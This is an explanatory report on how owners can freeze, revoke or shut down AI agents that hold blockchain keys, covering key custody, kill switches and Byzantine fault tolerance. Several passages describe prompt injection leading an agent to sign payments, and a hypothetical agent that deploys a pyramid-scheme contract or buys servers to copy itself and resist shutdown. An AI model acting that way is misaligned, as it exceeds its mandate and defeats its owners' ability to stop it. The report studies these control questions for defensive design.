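# Stopping an AI agent that holds blockchain keys: what Byzantine fault tolerance and threshold signatures guarantee

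## Keys, accounts and what it means to stop an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or making a payment, and other software carries them out. Some agents use a cryptographic key to control money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Anyone who can use the key can spend the money. Stopping such an agent therefore means dealing with both the program and the key, which are often kept in different places and controlled by different people.

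Most payments by agents are tiny so far. The x402 standard lets software pay for a web resource as part of the request. TRM Labs' *Who's Actually Paying?* counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains after May 2025, totaling about $52.7 million, an average of roughly 26 cents each. Some agents hold far larger sums, and the technology doesn't limit how much they can hold.

### The ledger, the key and the signature

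A blockchain records who owns what. Machines called validators jointly determine which transactions enter the record and in what order. Each keeps a copy of the record and runs the same checks. If few enough validators are faulty, an accepted transaction reaches finality, the point after which nobody can undo it. Most of the examples below come from Ethereum, a large blockchain that also runs programs.

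The simplest kind of account, here called a raw-key account, uses two numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key *k* is a secret that wallet software picks at random. The software computes the public key *P* from *k*, and nobody can feasibly compute *k* from *P*. To pay someone, the holder writes a message *m* (send 5 ether from this account to that one, with a serial number that prevents replays), computes a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*) and sends both to the network. Each validator then computes Verify(*P*, *m*, *s*), which is true only if the signer used *k* to sign exactly that message.

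Verification has no other inputs, so the result is the same whether the signer was a person, a model or a thief, and whether or not anyone had deceived them. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, therefore calls signing power a bearer asset, meaning that, like cash, it belongs in practice to whoever has it. A private key has no issuer who can cancel it the way a company can cancel a password to its web service. The money stays on the ledger, and owners hold only keys, as the Ethereum project's page *Ethereum accounts* explains. So deleting the key from an agent's computer takes nothing out of the account, and a copy of the key elsewhere still works.

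Ethereum's other kind of account has no private key. It belongs to a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger that can hold money. Validators run the contract only when a transaction calls it, and its code cannot change after deployment. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) concludes that no single party, including the original deployer, can modify or terminate a contract unless its design allows it. Many contracts do have an owner who can pause them or redirect them to new code, but the author has to include these powers before deployment.

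### From a model's proposal to a signed transaction

Algithami reviewed 317 works on agents and blockchains and divided the path from model to ledger into six stages. An agent that manages a firm's savings, for example, first observes balances, prices and perhaps some news. It then reasons about what they mean for the firm and plans an action, such as a proposal to swap one currency for another. At the authorisation stage, software or a person checks the proposal against limits. At the execution stage, a signing program produces the signature and sends the transaction. Finally, the agent verifies on the ledger that the result matches the plan. An error at an early stage can affect every later one. In a prompt injection attack, for instance, text that an attacker has placed where the model will read it can enter at the first stage and lead to a valid signature at the fifth.

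Only the last step of this path takes place on the chain. The model runs on ordinary computers elsewhere because, as Chainlink's *Understanding AI Agents in Crypto* notes, blockchains have little spare computing power. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes two computational worlds, one of adaptive agents reasoning under uncertainty and one of deterministic systems executing formal rules. In the usual arrangement, the chain governs the account, and its validators see a signed message but not the model behind it. The server's operator governs the model and can switch it off without asking the validators.

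An agent's payment is easiest to stop at the authorisation stage, before a signature exists. The wallet company MetaMask sells a wallet for agents that can check transactions at this stage. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, when the agent asks for a signature, the company's service may simulate the transaction, scan it for known threats and compare it with the owner's policies. If a policy requires a second check or the scan raises a flag, the request waits until the owner approves it by phone or email. Declining the request stops the payment completely, whereas the owner would need other people's cooperation to stop a payment that had already been signed and sent.

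### Five ways to hold the key

How much an owner can do depends mainly on where the key is. Five arrangements cover most of the field:

- The agent holds a raw key. The key lies in a file or in memory on the machine where the agent runs, and anything able to read it can spend the whole account.
- A smart account accepts a key of the agent's. A smart contract holds the money, and its rules fix what the agent's key may do; a key limited to certain actions, amounts or times is a session key.
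- Several parties hold shares of one key. Under a threshold signature scheme any *t* of the *N* shareholders can sign together and fewer than *t* cannot, so an agent's share may be useless without a human's.
- An enclave holds the key. An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and the program inside it signs whatever its own rules allow.
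- A network holds the shares and a contract gives the orders. Each machine in the network keeps one share, and together they sign when a smart contract instructs them to.

The raw key seems to be the most common of these. Erik Reppel, an engineering head at the exchange Coinbase, told HODL FM that most agents with wallets "just have a private key sitting on disk somewhere". Reppel was promoting an alternative at the time, but *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes the same habit among agents that sign software and documents. According to the paper, any tool the agent can call can read everything on the machine that the agent can, so one bad tool is enough to leak the key.

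Coinbase's product moves the key into an enclave. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) promise that the key is never exposed to the model and that owners can cap spending per session and per transaction. MetaMask lets customers choose between an enclave on its servers and a secret phrase that they keep themselves, from which the wallet derives the key. Only the enclave version has the trading modes that determine how MetaMask enforces spending policies.

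Protecting a key from theft does not prevent its misuse, because an attacker can use the key through the agent if the agent can be manipulated. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* analyses a setting in which a hardware device signs any request that arrives through a valid session, whether the operator wanted it or a sentence planted in a web page led the agent to make it.

Enclaves can also do the opposite and keep the key from humans. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* starts from the complaint that an agent's creator normally has its key too, and can act in its name without outsiders being able to tell. Sealing the key away from the creator would settle who is acting, but it would also remove the creator's easiest way to intervene. Knowing that a key is in an enclave therefore reveals little about who controls the agent unless one also knows whom the enclave shuts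 out.

### Freeze, revoke, correct, shut down

"Stopping an agent" can mean several different things. In this report, freezing means blocking assets from moving, revoking means ending a key's authority, correcting means undoing or repairing a past act, and shutting down means ending the agent's computation.

Suppose a firm runs a payment agent on a rented server. The agent has a session key to a smart account that holds 100,000 dollars in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer keeps its price at one dollar. A planted instruction leads the agent to send 20,000 of these tokens to a stranger, and the firm finds out after the payment is final.

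If the firm shuts down the server, the model stops, but the stranger still has the 20,000. If the attacker also copied the session key, the smart account will still accept transactions signed with it. If the firm instead revokes the session key, the copy stops working, but the money is still gone and the agent keeps running and can use any other account it has access to. The issuer of the stablecoin might freeze the stranger's address. That would stop the stranger from moving the 20,000 but wouldn't return it, and the agent could send the next 20,000 to a different address. The stranger might also pay everything back, perhaps under threat of a lawsuit. That would make up the loss but leave the agent, its key and the planted instruction unchanged.

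Each remedy also needs a different party's agreement. The server's operator can shut down the agent. Revoking the key requires the owner named in the smart account's rules, and validators to record the change. A freeze of this kind requires the issuer, and a correction requires the recipient or someone with power over the recipient's funds. A raw key on Ethereum can't be revoked, because the account has no rule for removing its own key. The closest substitute is for someone with a copy of the key to move the money away before the agent does.

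Most commercial "kill switches" for agents are a form of shutting down. The security company CrowdStrike released one in 2026 that cuts an agent off from its model at the gateway that carries AI traffic. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported that, at launch, the company was still developing controls over identities, applications and cloud systems. The missing controls matter because an agent that pays a vendor twice does so with a real employee or system login, as PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) points out. An agent without its model can make no new decisions, but the program around it may still send transactions that it signed earlier, and the agent's blockchain key still works after the gateway cuts it off.

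### Whether a blockchain makes an agent harder to stop

The best-known argument that holding blockchain keys makes an agent harder to stop comes from *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a position paper by Marino and Juels (2025, revised 2026). They argue that banks can freeze accounts and often reverse payments, and that governments can pressure banks, whereas blockchains were created partly to escape that kind of control. They call this independence sovereignty and pair it with immutability, which means that nobody can erase what the ledger has accepted. If an agent using a blockchain errs or pursues the wrong goal, these properties make its harms hard to halt and harder to reverse, a danger they call Autonomy. They also name two related dangers, Anonymity and Automaticity. The first arises because addresses carry no names, and the second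 because contracts pay out automatically, which makes it easier for an agent to recruit accomplices who would otherwise want some reason to trust it.

The paper's running example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent deploys a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Even if someone finds the agent and shuts it down, the contract stays on the ledger and can keep taking money from new victims. The example is hypothetical, and the paper argues from the properties of blockchains without measuring how often interventions fail. Still, the example illustrates well why shutting down an agent may not undo the harm it has caused.

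Under the heading "Alternate views", Marino and Juels concede that several existing mechanisms would make the harms milder. Exchanges and other on- and off-ramps, where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money or back, can identify customers and block them. Stablecoin contracts can let the issuer freeze funds. Ethereum's history has been rolled back at least once, and some contracts contain "escape hatches" that let someone halt or change them. Marino and Juels build on these mechanisms in their own proposals for spending limits, wallets that also need a human's signature, reversible transactions and kill switches in contracts.

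The concessions apply to more cases than their place at the end of the paper suggests. Agents on x402 pay for computing and data in stablecoins, according to the Ethereum project's page *AI agents*, so issuers may be able to freeze much of the money that agents now spend. The claim that nobody can freeze an account is much more accurate for ether in a raw-key account. Escape hatches, however, help least in the pyramid-scheme case, because the agent wrote the contract and had no reason to include one.

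Researchers disagree about how useful the ramps are for stopping an agent. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, proposes withdrawing financial access as a de facto kill switch. Denton argues that most meaningful economic activity still runs through regulated finance, and that even decentralised networks tend to grow a few dominant nodes. Marino and Juels reply, in effect, that an agent can learn to avoid such controls by picking exchanges in lax jurisdictions or using mixers, which blend many people's coins to hide their origin. Both may be right about different harms. Closing the exit limits what an agent can buy with its gains, but it doesn't help the victims of a contract that operates wholly on the chain.

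Juels is also an editor of *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by IC3, a research initiative on cryptocurrencies and smart contracts. The survey treats one popular version of the worry as a misconception. Companies selling wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it lets the agent earn, spend and "survive" on its own. The survey separates three ideas that this claim conflates. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, and today's agents have a good deal of it. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what people usually mean when they call a smart contract autonomous. Automation means only that a program can transact without a human approving each step.

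A wallet supplies the third. It does not make the model smarter, and the operator can still switch the model off by turning off the servers. Allen and colleagues add that automation does not require a blockchain, because programs can and do use ordinary financial systems. A blockchain can also offer neutrality, meaning that the network processes an agent's payment like anyone else's and censoring it is difficult.

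The two positions are compatible once we specify which component is supposed to resist being stopped. Marino and Juels use "Autonomy" mostly to mean execution autonomy, and in their example the contract has it. The agent that wrote the contract may run on a single rented machine that can be switched off. An agent gains execution autonomy of its own only if its computation moves to a place where no single operator can stop it. Marino and Juels point to projects that try to do this with networks of enclaves.

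Money could still help an agent resist shutdown. Marino and Juels count the ability to acquire resources as a step towards self-replication, because an agent with funds can pay for computing power. If it rents a second server and copies itself there, it becomes somewhat harder to stop. But it needs the skill to do this and a supplier willing to take its payment, and that supplier can then shut down the copy it hosts.

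## What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees about a transaction

A firm revokes its agent's session key by sending the validators a signed transaction, and the agent pays people in the same way. Both actions depend on the validators, a group of machines with different owners. Some of the machines may have crashed, and an attacker may control others. Byzantine fault tolerance is the branch of computer science that studies how many machines can fail in these ways before the rest can no longer agree. Its central results date from the 1980s and 1990s and apply to any machines that exchange messages.

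### The Byzantine generals

The field takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). In the problem, several divisions of an army surround a city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. In the version the paper solves, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. A traitor may do anything, such as telling one colleague to attack and another to retreat.

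With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave contradictory orders, because he sees the same two messages in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to obey the order to attack, so he has to attack in the other case too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander really did tell him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

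The result extends to larger armies. If 3*m* generals could cope with *m* traitors, three generals could cope with one, since each of the three could simulate a third of the larger group. So coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

Validators sign their votes, but that doesn't free them from the limit. If the commander signs his order, Lieutenant 2 can't invent a different one, and Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable messages the problem is solvable for any number of traitors. But they also assume that every message arrives and that a general can detect a missing one. On the internet, a validator that hears nothing from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or its message is slow.

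### Where the one-third limit comes from

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1982; journal version 1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long, every agreement protocol might run forever without deciding, even when no machine is malicious and only one can fail.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) avoided this problem by assuming slightly more about the network. In the version of partial synchrony that most blockchain protocols now assume, messages may be late for an unknown length of time, but eventually the network settles and every message arrives within some fixed bound. A slow network can then delay a decision but can't produce two conflicting ones. The paper won the Dijkstra Prize, and the prize citation, DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed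 Computing* (2007), credits it with helping people understand that a system can maintain safety at all times and make progress when the network is stable.

The limit on faulty validators follows from two requirements on quorum size. Suppose there are *n* validators, at most *f* of them are faulty, and a decision needs *q* votes.

- For liveness, the protocol has to work even if all *f* faulty validators stay silent, so the others must be able to form a quorum without them: *q* ≤ *n* − *f*.
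- For safety, two quorums must never approve conflicting blocks. Any two quorums have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. If all of these were faulty, they could vote for one block in the first quorum and another in the second. The overlap must therefore contain a correct validator, which votes only once: 2*q* − *n* > *f*.

Putting the largest allowed quorum, *n* − *f*, into the safety condition gives 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* > *f*, which simplifies to *n* > 3*f*. Since *n* and *f* are whole numbers, this means *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, the same bound as in the Byzantine generals problem.

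*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which introduced the protocol PBFT, derives this bound slightly differently. A machine has to act after hearing from *n* − *f* others, since *f* may never answer. But the silent machines may be honest but slow, in which case *f* of the answers came from faulty machines. The honest answers must still outnumber the faulty ones, so *n* − 2*f* > *f*.

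With 100 validators, *f* is 33 and a quorum is 67. Any two quorums share at least 34 validators, at least one of which is correct. The 67 correct validators can reach a quorum on their own, but if 34 validators refuse to vote, the other 66 cannot. Akash Network, a blockchain that runs a market for computing power, gives the same figures for its own protocol in its *Consensus Layer* documentation.

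The 100 equal validators used here are a simplification. On real chains, a validator locks up coins as a deposit, usually called its stake, and its vote is weighted in proportion to that stake. "A third of the validators" therefore means the holders of a third of the stake, which can be a small number of companies.

The limit also applies regardless of why machines fail. Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently, and advise operators to make this true by using different software, operating systems, root passwords and administrators. If 40 of the 100 validators run a program with the same serious bug, the bug can take the chain past its limit without anyone conspiring.

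### One round of Tendermint

Tendermint is a protocol that many blockchains use, and its rounds are relatively easy to follow. Buchman, Kwon and Milosevic (2018), in *The latest gossip on BFT consensus*, give the standard description. Suppose that a firm has sent out a transaction revoking its agent's key, and that it is waiting with others in the validators' pools of pending transactions. The validators add transactions in batches called blocks, and choose each block as follows:

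1. **Proposal.** A fixed rotation determines whose turn it is to propose. That validator collects waiting transactions into a block and sends it to the others, which have started a timer.
2. **Prevote.** Each validator checks the block. If the block is valid and arrived in time, the validator signs a prevote for it and sends this to everyone. Otherwise it votes for "nil", meaning no block.
3. **Precommit.** A validator that sees 67 prevotes for the block signs a second vote, the precommit. It also locks on the block. From then on it will not prevote for a different block unless it sees that the different block won 67 prevotes in a later round.
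4. **Commit.** A validator that sees 67 precommits for the block accepts it as final and moves on to the next one. No central party counts the votes, so each validator does this for itself.

If the proposer has crashed or the network is too slow, the timers run out, the validators vote nil, and the next validator in the rotation becomes proposer. The timers get longer with each new round for the same block, so they eventually exceed the actual delay of a network that has settled. A new proposer that knows of a block with 67 prevotes proposes that block again, which keeps validators from staying locked on different blocks. In PBFT, by contrast, a leader stays in place until enough of the others time out and vote to replace it.

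The second vote prevents correct validators from accepting different blocks. After the first vote, one validator may know that 67 prevotes exist while the others don't. If it accepted the block at that point and the network then failed, the others could move to a new round and choose a different one. It therefore waits for 67 precommits. At most 33 of the validators that sent them are faulty, so at least 34 are correct and have locked on the block. That leaves at most 66 validators that might support a rival, one short of a quorum. The proof by Buchman and colleagues that correct validators never accept conflicting blocks rests on this argument, and it holds regardless of how quickly messages arrive.

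*SoK*, a survey of research on Tendermint (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), reports a test in which 128 validators in 16 regions of the world took about 2.5 seconds per block on average. When the experimenters crashed 42 of them, just under a third, the chain slowed from 438 to 164 transactions per second but kept running. Crashing one more would have left too few votes to continue, and the chain would have halted.

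The proof covers one exact set of rules, and small changes to them can invalidate it. Vander Vos and Cason proposed a faster variant, Fast Tendermint, in August 2026. In October, *Revisiting Fast Tendermint* (Ranchal-Pedrosa, 2026) described a case in which correct validators running the variant could reach different decisions, along with two repairs. Lamport and colleagues had warned in 1982 that informal arguments about such algorithms go wrong at least as easily as in any other branch of mathematics or computing they knew.

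### Why every validator must run the same program

Validators that agree on blocks must also compute the same record from them. State machine replication achieves this by having every validator start from the same record and apply the same transactions in the same order. If the program that applies them is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, all correct validators end up with the same record.

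If an account holds 100 tokens and has signed two payments of 80, only one can succeed, and the validators must all reject the same one. They have already agreed on the order of the payments, so each can determine without another vote that the later one exceeds the remaining balance.

The program can't use anything that differs from machine to machine. Castro and Liskov had this problem with a file system, which records when someone last changed each file. If every machine used its own clock, the copies would soon differ. They solved this by having the leader propose a time, which the machines agree on together with the request. Each machine then follows a fixed rule and uses the larger of the proposed time and one more than the highest time recorded so far. A faulty leader can still propose a wrong time, so the other machines need a fixed rule like this one for handling it.

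A language model usually fails this test because its software often picks words partly at random, so two machines given the same prompt can get different answers. If the model runs off the chain, the validators don't have to reproduce its reasoning, but they can't check it either.

### A third can block, but writing takes two thirds

A block needs 67 votes out of 100 to become final, so any 34 validators can stop it by withholding their votes, even though no minority can finalize a block on its own. They can also use this power against a single transaction.

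A single validator can only delay a transaction, by leaving it out of the blocks it proposes. Once the turn passes to a correct validator that has the transaction, that validator includes it in its block. But validators that together hold a third or more of the votes can exclude the transaction for as long as they like by withholding their votes from every block that contains it, as Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi explain.

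The rest of the chain can keep running. When one of the 34 has its turn to propose a block, it leaves the transaction out, and the other 66 vote for the block because the omission doesn't make it invalid. Everyone else's payments still go through, but more slowly, because rounds in which the proposer includes the excluded transaction end without a result. In effect, 34 validators could freeze an agent's account while the other 66 followed the protocol exactly.

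The same 34 validators could not take the agent's money. Moving funds out of a raw-key account without a valid signature breaks the rules, so correct validators would vote nil on any block containing such a transfer. The block could be committed only if at least 67 validators switched to different rules. Even then, people running the old software on their own computers would see the block as invalid and could refuse to follow the new chain.

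A protocol's designers can choose a different balance between safety and liveness. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) gives the general limit. Under partial synchrony, a protocol can be safe against any group holding less than a fraction α of the validators, and live against any group holding less than a fraction β, if and only if α + 2β ≤ 1. If α and β are equal, each can be at most a third. Requiring more votes raises α and lowers β. The table applies the earlier overlap argument to a few quorum sizes.

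| Votes needed, out of 100 | Double-voting validators needed to finalise conflicting blocks | Refusals enough to block a transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 34 | 34 |
| 75 | 50 | 26 |
| 80 | 60 | 21 |
| 90 | 80 | 11 |

A higher quorum makes it harder to create two conflicting histories but easier to delay any one transaction, including one meant to stop an agent.

These numbers describe chains like Tendermint's, on which a block joins the chain only once it is final. On Ethereum, validators add blocks first and finalise them later. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) proposed this separation. In its design, miners added blocks, and a separate vote requiring two thirds of the deposits finalised checkpoints. On Ethereum today, validators add the blocks instead of miners.

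If more than a third of Ethereum's validators stop voting, checkpoints no longer become final, but new blocks keep appearing. A transaction can therefore be on the chain, and smart contracts can respond to it, before it is final. To keep a transaction off the chain, censors would have to make the other validators abandon every branch that contains it, which takes roughly half the voting weight instead of a third. Buterin and Griffith likewise say that suppressing evidence against a validator would take a "51% attack" on the miners.

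A third of the validators can block finality only temporarily, because of a mechanism called an inactivity leak. Validators that don't vote gradually lose their deposits, until those that do vote hold two thirds of the remaining deposits and can finalize blocks without them.

The leak creates a risk if the network splits in two. Each side treats the other's validators as absent and drains their deposits, so both sides can eventually reach two thirds and finalise conflicting checkpoints. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Blockchain's Robustness* (2024) calculates that this could take as little as 503 epochs (Ethereum's voting periods), or about two days, if honest validators divide evenly and faulty ones vote on both sides. So on Ethereum, unlike on Tendermint, safety depends partly on messages arriving within a reasonable time.

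### A stop order gets the same protection as a payment

None of these papers is about AI agents, but their theorems cover any valid transaction, so they also apply to an order revoking an agent's key. If fewer than a third of a Tendermint chain's validators are faulty, nobody can keep the firm's revocation off the chain indefinitely or remove it once it is final. An agent that controlled 20 of the 100 validators could delay the order by a few rounds but could not prevent it.

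The agent's payments have the same protection. A payment from the agent and a revocation from a human are both correctly signed messages, so validators have no reason to favour the revocation. If both are waiting, the result depends on which comes first, and the basic protocol has no rule that puts revocations ahead.

Liveness also sets no deadline. It guarantees that a transaction will eventually go through, but the wait is counted from the unknown moment when the network settles. That may matter a great deal to a firm that is losing money every minute. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe how an outsider who controls no validators could lengthen the delay. Because Tendermint's rotation is public, the attacker knows who will propose next and can flood each proposer with traffic in turn. Operators defend against this by placing relay machines between a validator and the public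 network. The attack would stop the agent's new payments as well as the order against the agent, so it helps an attacker mainly if the order was urgent for some reason other than stopping those payments.

"Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance" (Castro and Liskov, 1999) distinguishes replicas, the machines that maintain a service, from clients, which send it requests. On a blockchain, the validators are replicas and an agent with a key is a client. A misbehaving agent therefore doesn't count toward the *f* faults that the validators can tolerate. Safety holds no matter how many clients are faulty, even if they collude with faulty replicas.

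Safety means that all correct clients see the same operations take effect in the same order. If the program's operations preserve some rule, such as that no balance falls below zero, a faulty client can't break that rule. But it can still do a lot of harm within the rules. In Castro and Liskov's example, a client writes garbage to a shared file, and every replica stores it. A payment to a fraudster is a similar case. It has a valid signature and enough money behind it, so correct validators will approve it, and the protocol will protect it from later attempts to reverse it. Lamport and colleagues also left this problem aside. They wanted to prevent a few traitors from bringing about a bad plan, but said that "bad plan" would be hard to define formally and did not try.

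Castro and Liskov use access control to deal with faulty clients. The service checks whether a client has the right to perform each operation, and it can include an operation that revokes that right. Replication makes revocation much more dependable. In an ordinary system with 100 servers, a password cancellation may take time to reach every server, and an intruder can use the servers it hasn't reached. With replication, the revocation has one position in the agreed order, and every correct replica rejects any request from the client that comes later in that order. Castro and Liskov call this "a powerful mechanism to recover from attacks by faulty clients".

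The mechanism exists only if someone builds it into the program, as the author of a smart account can. For a raw-key account, the validators will indefinitely enforce the key's authority just as reliably.

The journal version of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) suggests offering clients narrow interfaces as another defence. A client that can call only a few operations has fewer ways to do damage before anyone notices. A session key that can only pay three named suppliers up to 500 dollars a day applies the same idea to an agent.

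### When too many validators are faulty

Everything so far assumes that the number of faulty validators stays within the limit. Suppose 34 of the 100 are faulty, and a network failure splits the 66 correct ones into two groups of 33. The faulty validators send one group votes for one block and the other group votes for a conflicting block. Each group counts 67 votes and considers its block final. The firm, connected to one group, sees its revocation of the agent's key take effect, while a merchant connected to the other group sees a payment made with that key become final.

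The protocol has now failed to prevent the conflict, but the signatures can still prove who caused it. Each of the 34 has signed two contradictory votes, and anyone who obtains both can verify them. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) formally defines this property, called accountable safety. Whenever safety fails, cryptographic proof can identify at least as many violators as are needed to cause the failure, with a negligible chance of wrongly accusing an honest validator. The paper's examples include Ethereum, PBFT and Tendermint.

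On chains with deposits, someone can submit the contradictory votes as a transaction, and the program destroys some or all of the validator's deposit, a penalty called slashing. In Buterin and Griffith's design, a validator can be slashed for voting for two different checkpoints at the same height, or for casting a vote whose span encloses the span of another of its votes. They prove that two conflicting checkpoints can't both become final unless validators with at least a third of the deposits commit one of these offences. The exception is the inactivity leak, which can produce conflicting final checkpoints without any offence.

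Slashing has other gaps. In Tendermint, a validator that has locked on one block can support another in a later round without the evidence that would justify the switch. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi call this amnesia, and Tendermint does not punish it because the validator never signed two conflicting votes in the same round. A chain that has lost liveness may also fail to process the transaction that would impose the penalty (*Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security*, 2022). And validators that have already withdrawn their deposits have nothing left to slash, so Buterin and Griffith propose holding deposits for about four months after a validator leaves to give evidence time to surface.

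Obstruction is much harder to punish than double-signing. When 34 validators withhold their votes to keep a transaction out, they sign nothing contradictory, and their silence may look like a bad connection. Some chains penalise validators for being offline, but the heavier penalties for double-signing don't apply. Validators that blocked an owner's stop order, or blocked a rogue agent's payments as a favour to its owner, would therefore risk less than validators that created two versions of the ledger.

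Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden study whether a chain can also repair itself after conflicting blocks have become final. They add a recovery procedure to an existing accountable protocol. A correct validator that discovers a conflict stops and sends the others a signed copy of the history it had accepted. A leader then proposes a list of provably guilty validators to expel and a history to restart from. The proposal needs votes from more than half of the remaining validators.

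A simple majority is enough because expelling the guilty validators raises the honest share of those that remain. Suppose 66 of the 100 validators are faulty. A conflict yields proof against at least 34 of them. Expelling those 34 leaves 66 validators, of which at most 32 are faulty, so the honest ones are a majority.

The same kind of counting shows how many times an attacker can repeat the attack. The attacker loses a third of all validators after the first conflict and needs a third of those left to cause a second. That is two ninths of the original number, so causing two conflicts takes five ninths in total. In a chain of 100 validators, an attacker with 34 to 55 can cause only one conflict, and an attacker with 56 to 66 can cause only two.

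All of this also requires messages to arrive within a known time limit around the time of the attack. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call this limit Δ*. It can be far longer than the usual delay, perhaps hours instead of seconds, and could allow for messages that people pass on by other means. If messages arrive within this limit, recovery undoes only transactions that became final within the last 2Δ*. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that without such a limit, no protocol can bound how far back recovery might have to go.

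They prefer an automatic procedure because a dispute over large sums may have no administrator whose decision everyone would accept. Buterin and Griffith instead rely on honest validators to start a separate chain by hand when they see obvious wrongdoing, and on the market to determine which of the two chains has value.

Under either approach, a transaction that looked final can disappear. If an owner's revocation became final an hour before an attack, the owner might find after the recovery that the agent's key works again and have to revoke it again. A payment by the agent could also disappear. But the recovery procedure selects transactions by when they became final and which history they belong to, so an owner could not use it to reverse a single bad payment.

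## Why revoking a key needs agreement on order

A revocation stops only the payments that come after it, so its effect is unclear until the validators agree on which payments came before it. Reaching that agreement is the slowest and most delicate part of running a blockchain. Research since 2019 has shown that payments can sometimes skip this step, but revocations usually can't.

### The consensus number

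Computer scientists compare shared objects by their consensus number, which Maurice Herlihy introduced in 1991. The definition involves processes, which are programs that run at unpredictable speeds, may crash at any moment, and communicate only through objects in shared memory. In the consensus problem, each process proposes a value, and all processes that finish must settle on the same proposed value. Each process that does not crash must finish in a finite number of its own steps, however many others crash. An object's consensus number is the largest number of processes that can solve this problem using objects of that type and ordinary memory cells.

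Ordinary cells, which processes can only read and write, have consensus number 1. Two processes that share only cells can't reliably establish which of them acted first. A box containing a single ball would solve the problem for two processes, since whichever takes the ball wins and the other finds the box empty. Herlihy proved that nobody can build an object with consensus number 2 for two processes out of objects with consensus number 1.

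### Accounts with one owner and with several

Bitcoin and most of its successors put every payment into one agreed order to prevent double-spending (spending the same money twice). *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proved that this ordering is unnecessary if every account has a single owner. A system of such accounts has consensus number 1.

In this construction, each owner records its payments in a list that only it can write to. To make a payment, the owner takes a snapshot of everyone's lists and computes its balance, which is the starting amount plus incoming payments minus outgoing ones. If the balance is large enough, the owner adds the payment to its list. Other processes may pay into the account between the snapshot and the new entry, but only the owner can take money out, and it makes one payment at a time. A balance that was sufficient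 at the snapshot is therefore still sufficient when the owner records the payment.

The argument fails as soon as two owners share an account, because both may see a balance of 100 and each pay out 80. Guerraoui and colleagues show that an account with *k* owners has consensus number *k*. Suppose three owners use a shared account of 6 coins to agree on a proposal. Each writes down a proposal, and then owner 1 tries to withdraw 5 coins, owner 2 tries to withdraw 4 and owner 3 tries to withdraw 3. Any two of these amounts total at least 7, so only one withdrawal can succeed. The remaining balance of 1, 2 or 3 coins matches the number of the owner who made the withdrawal, so everyone reads the balance and adopts that owner's proposal. For *k* owners, the account starts with 2*k* coins and owner *p* tries to withdraw 2*k* − *p*. Conversely, *k* owners who can reach consensus can run a shared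 account by agreeing on one payment after another, so the consensus number is exactly *k*.

A firm that keeps a copy of its agent's raw key has, in these terms, an account with two owners.

Guerraoui and colleagues also built a version for machines that exchange messages and may be Byzantine. An owner numbers its payments and broadcasts each one, and the other machines apply that owner's payments in the same order. With up to 100 machines, a preliminary version handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as a system based on consensus, with as little as half the delay.

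### Allow lists and deny lists

Rules about who may use an account usually rely on either an allow list, which admits only users a manager has added, or a deny list, which admits everyone except those a manager has added. Frey, Gestin and Raynal (2023) worked out how much agreement each needs in *The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects*.

Allow lists and deny lists have the same operations. A manager can add an entry. A process that wants access presents a proof that its entry is on the allow list, or that it isn't on the deny list. Anyone can read the record of valid proofs. Formally, the lists differ because deny lists must also follow a rule called anti-flickering. Once a proof has failed because of a revocation, every later proof for the same entry must fail too. Without this rule, a revoked user might be refused by one server and then accepted by another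 that hadn't yet received the revocation.

When an allow list flickers, a new user may be let in, turned away and let in again. This only delays someone the managers meant to admit, so an allow list has consensus number 1. A deny list has consensus number *k*, the number of processes that can present proofs.

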